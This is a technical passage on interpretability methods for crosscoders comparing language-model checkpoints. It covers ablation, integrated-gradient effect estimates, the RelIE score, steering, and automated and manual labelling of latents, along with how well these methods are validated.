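$$m(x) = \ln p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \ln p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

which is negative when the model prefers the correct token. The latent's indirect effect (IE) is the amount by which removing it raises m:

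$$\mathrm{IE}_j^c = m(x \mid f_j = 0) - m(x)$$

A positive effect means the latent was helping the checkpoint choose the right verb, and a negative effect means it was favouring the wrong one. Suppose removing a latent for plural nouns changes the predictions like this:

| Checkpoint | p(have) | p(has) | m | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, intact | 0.500 | 0.400 | −0.22 | |
| Earlier, latent removed | 0.475 | 0.420 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
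| Later, intact | 0.900 | 0.050 | −2.89 | |
| Later, latent removed | 0.880 | 0.066 | −2.59 | 0.30 |

The latent's effect is three times as large in the later checkpoint, although the probabilities change slightly less there. This is because m uses logarithms, and the probability of "has" rises by about a third in the later checkpoint but only by a twentieth in the earlier one.

Ablation is less straightforward in a crosscoder than in a single-model dictionary because f_j is computed from both checkpoints together. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that f_j therefore doesn't show which model made the latent active. If only the later checkpoint has the feature on some token, the latent is still active there. Ablating it in the earlier checkpoint then subtracts a vector that the activation never contained, so the measured effect is not the effect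 of removing the feature.

Yu and colleagues studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. Their remedy is to put the same student checkpoint's activation in both of the crosscoder's student inputs, so that the student side's contribution depends only on that checkpoint. This works well when the two students are nearly identical, and the difference between theirs was only 7 to 12 percent of the length of their activations. Distant pretraining checkpoints differ far more, so the encoder would receive input combinations unlike any it was trained on. A simpler precaution in pretraining is to count an earlier checkpoint's effect only on tokens where its activation extends along the latent's decoder vector for that checkpoint.

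### Estimating every effect at once

Ablating latents one by one is slow. Bayazit and colleagues have 3,577 English test prompts and 16,384 latents, so ablating every latent on every prompt would take about 59 million runs for each checkpoint. Skipping inactive latents helps, but about 190 are active on each token, so a five-token prompt could still need up to 950 runs.

Gradients can estimate all the effects together. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of m with respect to every latent's activation. Multiplying a latent's slope by the change in its activation, from f_j down to 0, predicts the effect of removing it. This prediction fails when the slope isn't constant. If a latent has an activation of 4, and m falls by 1 as the activation rises from 0 to 1 but stays flat after that, removing the latent raises m by 1. But the slope at 4 is zero, so the gradient predicts no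 effect.

Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between zero and the real activation. With the ten steps that Bayazit and colleagues use, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j = -f_j \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\right|_{\frac{k}{10}\mathbf{f}}$$

where **f** is the list of latent activations. In the example, the slope is −1 at activations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at the other seven steps. The average is −0.3 and the estimate is 1.2, which is close to the true effect of 1. The English test now takes 35,770 runs per checkpoint, each with a backward pass, however large the dictionary is.

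Using the same ten steps for every latent requires scaling all the latents down together. The estimate can then differ from an exact ablation when two latents have the same effect. Suppose latents A and B both have activation 1, and m = −2 × min(1, A + B). Removing either latent alone leaves m unchanged, so exact ablation gives each an effect of 0, even though removing both raises m by 2. Integrated gradients give each latent an effect of about 1, because the slope is −2 over the lower half of the path, where A + B is below 1.

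Redundant latents may be common in large dictionaries. For example, several latents can detect overlapping kinds of plural noun. A zero effect under exact ablation is therefore weak evidence that a latent does nothing. If integrated gradients attribute a clear effect to the same latent, the next step is to ablate it together with others that are active on the same tokens.

Ablation can also produce activations the model never has on real text. A rare latent is usually at zero, so setting it to zero is a mild change. But for a latent that is active on most tokens, zero may be far outside the usual range, and later layers may respond to the unusual value itself. This matters here because exclusive latents tend to be active more often than shared ones. For frequently active latents, replacing the activation with its average over ordinary text is less disruptive. Integrated gradients can have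 the same problem because they use activations in which every latent is at a fraction of its strength. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, though they cite earlier work in which gradient estimates correlated strongly with the results of exact interventions.

### RelIE: comparing effects between checkpoints

To find out when a latent matters, Bayazit and colleagues divide one checkpoint's absolute effect by the total:

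$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j = \frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j^{\text{late}}|}{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j^{\text{early}}| + |\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j^{\text{late}}|}$$

If a latent's effect is 0.1 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.3 in the later one, its RelIE is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. They assign a latent to the earlier checkpoint if its RelIE is below 0.3, to the later one if it is above 0.7, and to both otherwise. With three checkpoints, each latent gets three shares that add up to 1.

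RelIE can be high even when the effects are tiny. Effects of 0.001 and 0.01 give 0.91, but both could be noise. Bayazit and colleagues therefore average each effect over the prompts and set averages below 0.1 to zero before taking the ratio. An effect of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong verb against the right one by about 1.1, so the cutoff removes only small effects. But it also distorts scores when an effect is just below 0.1. For example, effects of 0.09 and 0.11 would give 0.55 without the cutoff, but give 1 with it. A RelIE of 1 can therefore mean that the earlier effect fell just short of the cutoff, so the two original effects should be reported beside the ratio.

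Taking absolute values hides changes of sign. A latent with an effect of −0.3 early and +0.3 late scores 0.5, the same as a latent whose effect did not change. Averaging over prompts can hide effects too. A latent that favours plural verbs helps with plural subjects and hurts with singular ones, so its average effect may be close to zero on a balanced test.

The score also depends on the choice of m. In the "octopi" example, the gap between the probabilities of "have" and "has" shrinks by 0.045 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.036 in the later one. The later checkpoint's share is 0.44 by this measure, instead of 0.75. Logarithms are a reasonable choice, but it is hard to call a latent new if its score crosses 0.5 when the measure changes.

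For small effects, a simple approximation relates RelIE to the decoder norms. If s is how strongly m responds to a unit step along the latent's direction, then an indirect effect is roughly f_j‖**d**_j‖s, and

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|\,|s^{\text{late}}|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\|\,|s^{\text{early}}| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|\,|s^{\text{late}}|}$$

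When both checkpoints respond equally, RelIE equals RelDec, the norm score that Bayazit and colleagues use. RelIE adds information when the checkpoints respond differently. For example, a latent with equal decoder norms and a RelIE of 0.9 represents a feature that the earlier checkpoint already had but hardly used for the task. A list of exclusive latents omits such features.

An L1 penalty can also distort RelIE. If the penalty has shrunk a latent's decoder vector for the earlier checkpoint to zero, ablation subtracts nothing from that checkpoint, so the effect there is zero and RelIE is 1. In the shrinkage example above, the feature had strength 3 in the later checkpoint and 0.9 in the earlier one. If both checkpoints respond equally per unit of feature strength, the true share is 3/3.9, or 0.77. Exact ablation has the same error because it subtracts the same zero vector. All the dictionaries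 of Bayazit and colleagues use an L1 penalty, so a high RelIE shows that the later checkpoint relies on a latent, but latent scaling is still needed to show that the earlier one lacked the feature.

### What mattered for grammar during pretraining

Bayazit and colleagues computed these effects for billion-parameter Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models at the checkpoints they had chosen based on accuracy and activation similarity. All the tests concern subject-verb agreement. For Pythia and OLMo, they used four groups of English prompts from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Two groups have regular or irregular plural subjects, and two put a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer". For BLOOM, they used MultiBLiMP, which covers six of BLOOM's languages, and 4,760 English and French prompts from CLAMS.

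The annotators who described each checkpoint's top ten latents did not see the RelIE scores, so knowing when a latent mattered could not influence the descriptions. These are some of the results for Pythia:

| What activates the latent | Share at 1B tokens | Share at 4B | Share at 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
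| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As training proceeds, the latents generally shift from detecting particular strings of letters to detecting grammatical classes. In the comparison of 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the latents that belonged to the earlier checkpoint included detectors for the endings "-ese" and "-ara". The comparison of 1 billion and 4 billion tokens added latents for regular plural nouns and for nouns after words such as "many" and "most". The model kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy levelled off at 4 billion tokens. Many of the hundred latents with the largest effects in the comparison of 4 billion and 286 billion tokens belonged almost entirely to one checkpoint or the other.

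This pattern has exceptions. In OLMo, a latent for nouns formed from verbs had an effect only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints, whereas the similar latent in Pythia had an effect mainly at the end of training. Three of the seven latents specific to OLMo's final checkpoint detect line breaks, which doesn't fit well with a steady move towards grammar. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that OLMo may keep surface-level detectors longer than Pythia does. It is unclear why a line-break latent should influence the verb in a short phrase, but a latent may affect agreement on text other than the text that activates it most strongly.

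In BLOOM, several early latents, such as one for the heads of main verbs in English, worked in only one language. Later checkpoints relied more on latents that worked across languages. Languages shared the most top-ten latents at the final checkpoint, especially languages written in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages, and most of the latents Hindi did share concerned punctuation.

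Latents specific to the latest checkpoints were often the hardest to describe. When Bayazit and colleagues compared three BLOOM checkpoints on CLAMS, they found no clear role for 5 of the 6 latents specific to the last one. When they compared Pythia checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, they found none for 8 of 17. A latent with a large effect therefore deserves attention, but a person may not learn anything by inspecting it.

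A latent can also rank highly because of how the test prompts are worded. One BLOOM latent detects the concept of a boss, in words such as "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". Bayazit and colleagues think it ranks highly because that noun is common in the test prompts. Using several prompt sets with different vocabulary, and keeping only the latents that matter on most of them, would remove many such cases.

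### How well RelIE matches exact ablation

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten latents with the largest estimated effects for each group of BLiMP prompts and ablated them one at a time. For each latent, they divided the change in the later checkpoint by the change in the earlier one. They then ranked the latents by this ratio and compared the ranking with those from RelIE and RelDec using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

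| Comparison | RelDec | RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 128M and 1B tokens | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia, 1B and 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia, 4B and 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo, 2B and 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo, 4B and 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo, 33B and 3,048B | 0.797 | 0.932 |

RelIE scored higher than RelDec in every comparison except OLMo's 4 billion against 33 billion tokens. The published averages are 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for RelDec on Pythia, and 0.952 and 0.843 on OLMo. But the OLMo rows in the same table average 0.939 and 0.888, which makes RelIE's advantage there about half the published one. RelDec does worst at Pythia's earliest pair, on one group of prompts with a distracting noun, where its correlation is 0.316. The model was close to guessing at 128 million tokens, and the length of a decoder vector is weak evidence of whether such a model uses the feature.

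These correlations show that the ten-step estimate ranks latents well among those it scores highly. They don't show how often it misses latents with large true effects, because Bayazit and colleagues ablated only latents that already had large estimated effects. Ablating a random sample of the remaining active latents would show the miss rate. The test also favours RelIE, because RelIE estimates the quantity that the ablations measure, on the same task.

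Exact ablation may be feasible by this stage of triage. If norm ranking and latent scaling leave 200 candidates, ablating each on 500 short prompts takes 100,000 runs per checkpoint. Integrated gradients are still useful for scanning the whole dictionary, including shared latents whose use has changed, and for finding redundant latents that ablating one at a time would miss.

### Adding sets of latents

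Minder and colleagues tested which latents are enough to make a base model's activations work like a chat model's, whereas ablation shows what a model loses without a latent. They chose a set of latents and took what each one contributes to the chat model's reconstruction, f_j**d**_j^chat. They added these vectors to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the real chat model's. The baseline is the divergence when nothing is added to the base activation. A set that leaves a smaller divergence than another contains more of what makes the chat model different.

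They ranked 3,176 latents from each Gemma dictionary by decoder norm and added either the upper or the lower half. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap on the second to tenth tokens of the reply, and the lower half closed 6 percent. In that dictionary, then, a more one-sided decoder norm goes with a larger effect on behaviour. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead produced a difference between the halves and nearly matched the BatchTopK result on those early tokens. Repeating the L1 test on 700,000 tokens from a different set of conversations gave the same pattern.

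This result is the best evidence that the earlier ranking steps find latents that matter to behaviour, though it concerns chat-tuning and not pretraining. Testing the latents in halves also avoids the redundancy problem, since latents that do the same job usually have similar scores and so fall in the same half. But each half contains 1,588 latents, and the result doesn't show which of them matter. Splitting the better half again and repeating the test would narrow the search, although two latents that work only in combination could end up in different quarters and both appear useless.

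Changing a set of latents can also affect behaviour merely because it changes the activations a lot. Yu and colleagues controlled for this when comparing student models trained with and without an extra stage before distillation. Average accuracy on three mathematics contests was 22.0 percent with the extra stage and 17.6 percent without it. Changing how active the latents were in the weaker student, to match the pattern from the extra stage, brought its accuracy close to the stronger one's. Applying the same changes to shuffled latents did not raise its accuracy in this way. A fair control for a set of exclusive latents would similarly be a random set of the same size, active about as often and with decoder vectors of about the same length.

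Even the whole dictionary leaves much of the difference between the models unexplained. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and kept the base model's error, they closed 78 percent of the gap on early tokens and 59 percent over full responses. Keeping the base reconstruction and replacing only the error did more than twice as badly on early tokens, but slightly better over full responses. So over full responses, at least as much of the difference lies outside the dictionary as inside it, and tests of individual latents can't find the part outside.

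The same is likely in pretraining. Replacing Pythia's activations at the 286-billion-token checkpoint with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.48, so the reconstruction error there contains a lot of information the model uses. If the shortlisted latents explain little of a behaviour, missing features are as plausible an explanation as redundant ones.

### Splicing distant pretraining checkpoints

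The hybrid works for Gemma because the chat model's upper layers can use the base model's activations. Fine-tuning left most directions unchanged, so the base model's direction for French still represents French in the chat model. No published study appears to have tried the same hybrid with pretraining checkpoints. If one checkpoint came before the turn in directions near step 1,000 and the other after it, the later checkpoint's upper layers probably couldn't use the earlier directions. The starting gap would then be huge, and adding almost any latents in their later directions might reduce it, including latents for features that the earlier checkpoint already had.

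A researcher can quickly test whether a splice makes sense by running the earlier checkpoint's activations through the later checkpoint's upper layers, with nothing added, and comparing the loss with the earlier checkpoint's normal loss. If the losses are close, the two checkpoints still use similar directions, as neighbouring checkpoints late in a run may. If the spliced model's loss is much higher, the increase mostly reflects a mismatch between the directions the two checkpoints use.

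When the splice is usable, the method needs to add f_j(**d**_j^late − **d**_j^early) instead of the full later decoder vector. Adding the full vector is harmless when the earlier vector is close to zero, but it counts the feature twice when the earlier checkpoint also has the latent.

When the checkpoints are far apart, it is safer to intervene only on the later one. We can subtract f_j**d**_j^late for every latent in a set of candidates and measure how much the later checkpoint's predictions change. This avoids having to translate activations between models. It shows how much the later checkpoint depends on the set, but not whether the set would be enough to make the earlier checkpoint behave like the later one.

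### Measuring effects without a task

Measuring a latent's indirect effect requires a test for a specific behaviour. A latent for flattering the user has no effect on subject-verb agreement in "The octopi have", so a triage based only on agreement would rank it last. Adding tasks helps catch known risks, but not behaviours that nobody has thought to test.

KL divergence on ordinary text is the obvious substitute. Instead of comparing two particular words, the researcher ablates a latent in the later checkpoint and measures how far its whole prediction moves:

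$$D_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{late}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p^{\text{late}}_{f_j = 0}(\cdot \mid x_i)\right)$$

This works for any latent that is active somewhere in the sample, but averaging over all tokens favours common latents. Suppose latent A is active on 5 percent of tokens and ablating it gives a KL of 0.02 on each of them. Latent B is active on one token in 10,000, and ablating it gives a KL of 2 each time. The averages are 0.001 and 0.0002, so A ranks higher, even though B has a hundred times the effect when it is active. Averaging only over the tokens on which a latent is active reverses the order. Someone looking for rare but important behaviour should use this second average and collect text for each latent separately, so that the rare ones have enough examples.

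The gradient shortcut works less well with KL, which is zero when nothing has changed and rises in every direction from there, so its slope at the real activation is zero for every latent. Integrated gradients would measure slopes at points where all the latents are weaker, which mixes their effects together. Exact ablation avoids both problems and doesn't take much compute for a short list. With 200 candidates and 100 passages for each, it takes 20,000 runs with the latent removed, plus one normal run per passage for comparison.

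KL also doesn't measure how important a change is. Removing a latent that controls the spacing after a full stop may change the model's predictions more than removing one for deception, and a latent whose trigger never occurs in the sample gets no score. I would use KL to order the verified latents for reading and record task effects in a separate column, so that a latent that ranks high on either measure gets attention.

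### Steering

Steering adds a latent's direction to the activation whether or not the latent is active:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{late}}(x) \;\to\; \mathbf{h}^{\text{late}}(x) + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|}$$

In steering, the strength α controls how much of the latent is added. The test in which adding a single latent made a Gemma hybrid stop offering to discuss "concerns" used steering. Steering complements ablation because it can show what a latent does on text where it would normally be inactive, so the researcher doesn't first need to find what activates it.

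For a chat model, the natural way to see the effect of steering a latent is to generate replies with and without steering. An early pretraining checkpoint writes too poorly for this, so comparing next-token probabilities is more useful. A program can list the words whose probabilities rise and fall most over a few hundred varied prompts. If steering a latent for nouns ending in "-ists" consistently makes plural verbs more likely, the list connects the latent to subject-verb agreement, which the activating text alone would not.

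The main difficulty is choosing α. A weak push may do nothing, while a strong one takes the activation outside its normal range and can produce repetitive or incoherent text whatever the latent represents. The latent's typical contribution on tokens where it is active, f_j‖**d**_j‖, is a sensible starting point. Pushing by the same amount in a few random directions shows how much of the change any push of that size would cause.

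Steering can also exaggerate a latent's importance, since it shows what the model would do with a feature that may rarely occur, so it is a poor way to rank a long list. It is most useful for a verified exclusive latent that has shown no effect under ablation. If moderate steering makes a recognisable group of words more likely, the later layers can already use the direction, and the latent should stay on the list even though no test has yet found where the model relies on it.

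## Writing and scoring automatic labels

Causal tests show how much a latent matters but not what it responds to. Even a strict filter may leave hundreds of latents to read, so researchers have a language model, the labeller, write a label for each one from passages that activate it. Another language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the latent is active in new text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built this pipeline for sparse autoencoders on finished models. Minder and colleagues later applied it to crosscoders.

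### From activating text to a label

The pipeline starts by running a large sample of text through the model and recording where each latent is active. For a crosscoder, the text has to be run through both checkpoints, because each latent's activation depends on both. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which was too few for rare latents. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30 percent were active no more than 200 times and 15 percent were never active. Text closer to the dictionary's training data reduced these shares to 15 percent and 1 percent. The original pretraining text for Pythia and OLMo is public, so it is the natural choice for those models.

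The next step is to choose which passages to show the labeller. Using only those with the strongest activations can make the label too narrow. Suppose a latent is most active on "biologists" and "chemists" and weakly active on many other nouns for people. A label based on the strongest examples would be "scientists", which misses most of the text on which the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples were generally concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, while labels based on examples from the whole range of activations were sometimes too vague to be useful. On average, sampling the whole range gave better scores.

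Minder and colleagues sort a latent's activating passages by strength, divide them into thirds and take ten from each. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, writes a label based on these thirty passages. In the original pipeline, each passage is 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. Passages this short may not show what they have in common if, for example, the latent is active only in the second half of long legal documents.

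### Detection and fuzzing

The scorer receives the label and a mixture of new passages, some of which activate the latent and some of which don't. It has to pick out the activating ones. The detection score is its accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{activating passages accepted} + \text{non-activating passages rejected}}{\text{all passages}}$$

With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, guessing gives a score of 0.5. Minder and colleagues use thirty new activating passages, again ten from each third of the latent's activation range. If they used only the strongest third, a narrow label such as "scientists" would score well despite missing most of the latent's activity.

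Fuzzing is a test related to detection, except that it requires the scorer to know which word in a passage activates the latent. It marks particular tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. A label with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score often names the right words but not the contexts in which the latent is active. The label "the word 'that'" would have this problem if the latent were active on "that" only when it introduces a clause.

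Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against passages of text to see how well the scores match human judgement. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation, an older method in which the scorer predicts the activation strength at every token. Detection therefore matches human ratings about as well as simulation and takes much less compute, but it still ranks many labels differently than a person would.

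### Why similar negatives make a harder test

The non-activating passages, or negatives, affect the score as much as the label does. Suppose a latent is active on nouns ending in "-ists", such as "elitists" and "pharmacists". One label correctly describes the ending, while another says only "groups of people". The scorer sees thirty activating passages and thirty negatives, which are either random or similar in meaning to the activating text:

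| Label | Activating passages accepted | Random negatives accepted | Score with random negatives | Similar negatives accepted | Score with similar negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 27 | 1 | 93% | 18 | 65% |
| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 27 | 0 | 95% | 3 | 90% |

Random passages rarely mention a group of people, so the vague label scores almost as well as the precise one. The similar negatives contain words such as "teachers" and "voters", which fit the vague label even though the latent is inactive on them.

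A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also does not reflect how rare most latents are. Suppose this latent is active in one passage in 1,000, or 1,000 passages in a million. At the rates in the random test, the label "groups of people" would match 900 of those 1,000 passages and about 33,000 of the others. Fewer than 3 percent of the matching passages would activate the latent.

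Minder and colleagues choose similar negatives automatically. They join a latent's activating passages into one string and embed it with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into a vector representing its meaning. They then pick the non-activating passages whose vectors are closest to that vector. They note that this makes the test strictly harder than one with random negatives.

Joining the passages may weaken the test for latents with several unrelated meanings, because the combined vector can be unlike any of those meanings. Similarity of meaning is also the wrong criterion for many latents at early checkpoints. For a latent that detects the word fragment "-ans", passages on a similar subject are easy to reject if they don't contain the fragment. The hardest negatives would be passages that contain "-ans" but don't activate the latent. In pretraining comparisons, it makes sense to choose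 some negatives for their similar meaning and others for sharing tokens with the activating text.

### Scores for false and real candidates

Minder and colleagues compared label detection scores for the 3,176 chat-only latents in Gemma's L1 dictionary with those for the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest decoder-norm scores. They grouped the latents by ν, the latent-scaling ratio that is near 0 for exclusive latents and near 1 for shared ones. In the L1 dictionary, the latents with the highest ν had clearly lower scores, while those with low ν scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents. Scores in the BatchTopK dictionary were about the same across all values of ν.

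Latent Decoupling could explain the low scores. When an L1 crosscoder splits a shared concept between several latents, each latent covers only some of the text that contains the concept. The label would describe the whole concept, so it would also fit many passages where the latent is inactive. Scores would drop when such passages appear among the similar negatives. Minder and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their result concerns a base model and its chat version, not pretraining checkpoints.

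The similar BatchTopK scores show why labels can't replace latent scaling. Only 134 of those 3,176 latents meet the norm cutoff for chat-only latents, so most of the group also has a substantial decoder vector in the base model. Their labels were just as accurate. A good label shows that a latent has a describable pattern, which is equally possible for new and old latents.

### High scores from untrained networks

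A latent can have a high label score even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this on Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on fully trained models, on the same models with randomised weights, and on the published step-0 snapshots, taken before training. They labelled and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in larger models. In the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, latents from the random versions scored lower.

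This is possible because even a random network represents each occurrence of a token in a similar way. A dictionary can therefore contain a latent for the word "however" that has a simple, accurate label. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, scores fell close to chance.

To separate simple latents from more abstract ones, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread across different tokens:

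$$H_j = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the same passages the labeller sees. A latent active only on "-ans" has an entropy of 0, and one active equally on eight prepositions has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough guide, since a latent that responds to unrelated words also has high entropy.

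This matters for crosscoders trained on early checkpoints, where accurate labels may mostly describe single words. Latents like these can still be useful, as with the "-ans" detector that Bayazit and colleagues found in Pythia, which influenced subject-verb agreement. But a high average score doesn't show that the model has learned grammar. Pythia's step-0 snapshot is a useful baseline. If labels at an early checkpoint score no better than labels at step 0, we can learn little from the scores about what training has added.

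In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held either the directions of a dictionary's latents or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so an accurate label can't replace a causal test.

### What a low score can mean

A low-scoring candidate may be a false exclusive, but if it has passed latent scaling, other explanations are more likely. Exclusive latents often respond to several unrelated things, and no single short label can describe them all. *SAGE* (2025), one of several recent systems built to handle this, argues that labels written in a single pass often fail to capture latents with multiple meanings. A reader can check for multiple meanings by grouping the activating passages by similarity and labelling each group separately.

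The labeller may also lack the concept a latent represents. A person reading chess notation without knowing the rules might describe it as "letters and numbers", and a language model could similarly miss a pattern it has no words for. Such a latent could be the most interesting one on the list. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* marks latents as uninterpretable when their detection score is below 0.8, but warns that they may represent valid patterns that are hard to put into words.

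Chance also affects whether a label passes. That study scores each label on 20 passages, ten of the latent's strongest and ten random ones. A label that is right 85 percent of the time will get fewer than 16 right, and so miss the cutoff, about one time in six. Using 60 passages makes the score more precise. Scores also aren't comparable between studies that use different tests. The 88 percent average in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* comes from the strongest activations and random negatives, so the same labels would probably score lower on the test that Minder and colleagues use.

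Discarding latents with low label scores is risky when the aim is to notice something unfamiliar, because it removes the latents that are hardest to label automatically. A safer rule is to keep every verified exclusive latent with a large causal effect, whatever its label score, and use the score to decide how to review it. A quick check of the label may be enough when the score is high, but the reader needs to see the passages themselves when it is low.

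### Annotating latents by hand

Bayazit and colleagues did the labelling for their pretraining crosscoders themselves, by reading the pretraining text that activated each latent most strongly. For each latent, the annotator answered these questions:

1. **Description:** How does the latent behave?
2. **Interpretability:** On a scale from 0 to 1, how well do the examples fit the description, and does the latent consistently activate on similar tokens, or make similar tokens more or less likely?
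3. **Complexity:** On a scale from 0 to 1, how broad or varied is the behaviour?
4. **Languages, for BLOOM only:** In which languages is the latent most active?

The annotators answered without seeing the RelIE values. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translation tools and had at least one native speaker check the result.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation process is partly subjective. It also relies on passages that strongly activate the latent, so a description such as "groups of people" could fit every passage and still be far too broad. Adding ten similar passages on which the latent is inactive would expose this. Having two people annotate some of the same latents would show how much the descriptions depend on the annotator.

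They report that latents from early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret, but their Pythia annotations don't clearly support this. They left 5 of 18 latents without a description in the comparison of 128 million and 1 billion tokens, and 3 of 18 in the comparison of 1 billion and 4 billion. In the last pairwise comparison, 8 of 17 had no clear role. These samples are small and include only latents with large effects on subject-verb agreement, so they don't refute the general claim, but they suggest that late checkpoints need at least as much human attention as early ones.

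### Labels based on what a latent promotes

Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across a sample of latents, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on output, so some apparent failures of labelling come from describing a latent's input instead of its effect on output.

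The simplest way to find the words a latent promotes is to compare its decoder vector with the model's output vector for each word **u**_v:

$$s_v = \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}$$

The words with the highest values are those the latent directly makes more likely. For a latent at a middle layer, this list leaves out the latent's effects through later layers, so the list obtained by steering is better, though it takes more computation. The labeller can describe the list of words, the activating passages, or both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining the two kinds of evidence consistently gave the best descriptions, judged both by what activates a latent and by how the latent affects the output.

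Bayazit and colleagues' hand-written labels often describe both what a latent detects and what it promotes. One Pythia latent, for example, detects nouns ending in "-ists" and promotes plural verbs or prepositions.

Output labels are especially useful with a crosscoder because the two checkpoints share each latent's activation. A label based on activating text therefore can't describe a change between them, but the words a latent promotes can differ between checkpoints. If a latent for plural nouns promotes nothing in particular at the earlier checkpoint but promotes "have" and "are" at the later one, training has probably given an old feature a new use. Writing a separate output label for each checkpoint would reveal such changes, including in shared latents, although no published study appears to have done this across pretraining.

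### Testing and revising labels

A plausible label can be wrong. One direct check is to have a language model write new text that fits the label, then measure whether the text activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used this test on labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of dictionaries and automated labels. One latent was labeled as detecting web development instructions, but text written to fit that label did not activate it; the latent responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another was labeled as detecting third-person singular verbs but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In a comparison of pretraining checkpoints, an error like the second could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned subject-verb agreement.

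Labels in ordinary language can also be unreliable because their wording is vague or inconsistent, as Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note. Their paper, *Semantic Regexes*, replaces these labels with a structured language for describing text patterns. The structured labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, and were shorter and more consistent. Consistency helps when comparing labels across many checkpoints, because "plural human nouns" and "words for groups of people" could otherwise be mistaken for two different discoveries.

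AI agents can also test and revise labels repeatedly. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes a label, then writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The agent measures the activations, scores the label on seven metrics and revises it to fix the weakest results. For one latent, revision changed the label from understanding technology and troubleshooting to informal French. When several different labels do about equally well, the system reports that the latent has several meanings.

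Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised label ranked above the original:

| Model writing the labels | Latents tested | Revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because one original label competes with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first about 80 percent of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on passages the agent had not seen. The individual examples are more persuasive, and revision is probably worthwhile for latents with a large effect but a poor label. All this work on testing and revising labels used finished models.

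### Filtering labels for safety

A language model can also pick out latents that seem relevant to safety, either after they are labelled or, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, in the same step. There, Claude Opus describes each latent, says whether it relates to harmful content or behaviour, and gives a reason. The prompt lists discrimination, censorship, deception, security vulnerabilities, medical misinformation, violence, sexual content and anything else of concern. The filter is deliberately broad, and one worked example in the prompt flags advice to stop eating gluten, dairy or sugar. The researchers then tested flagged latents by steering.

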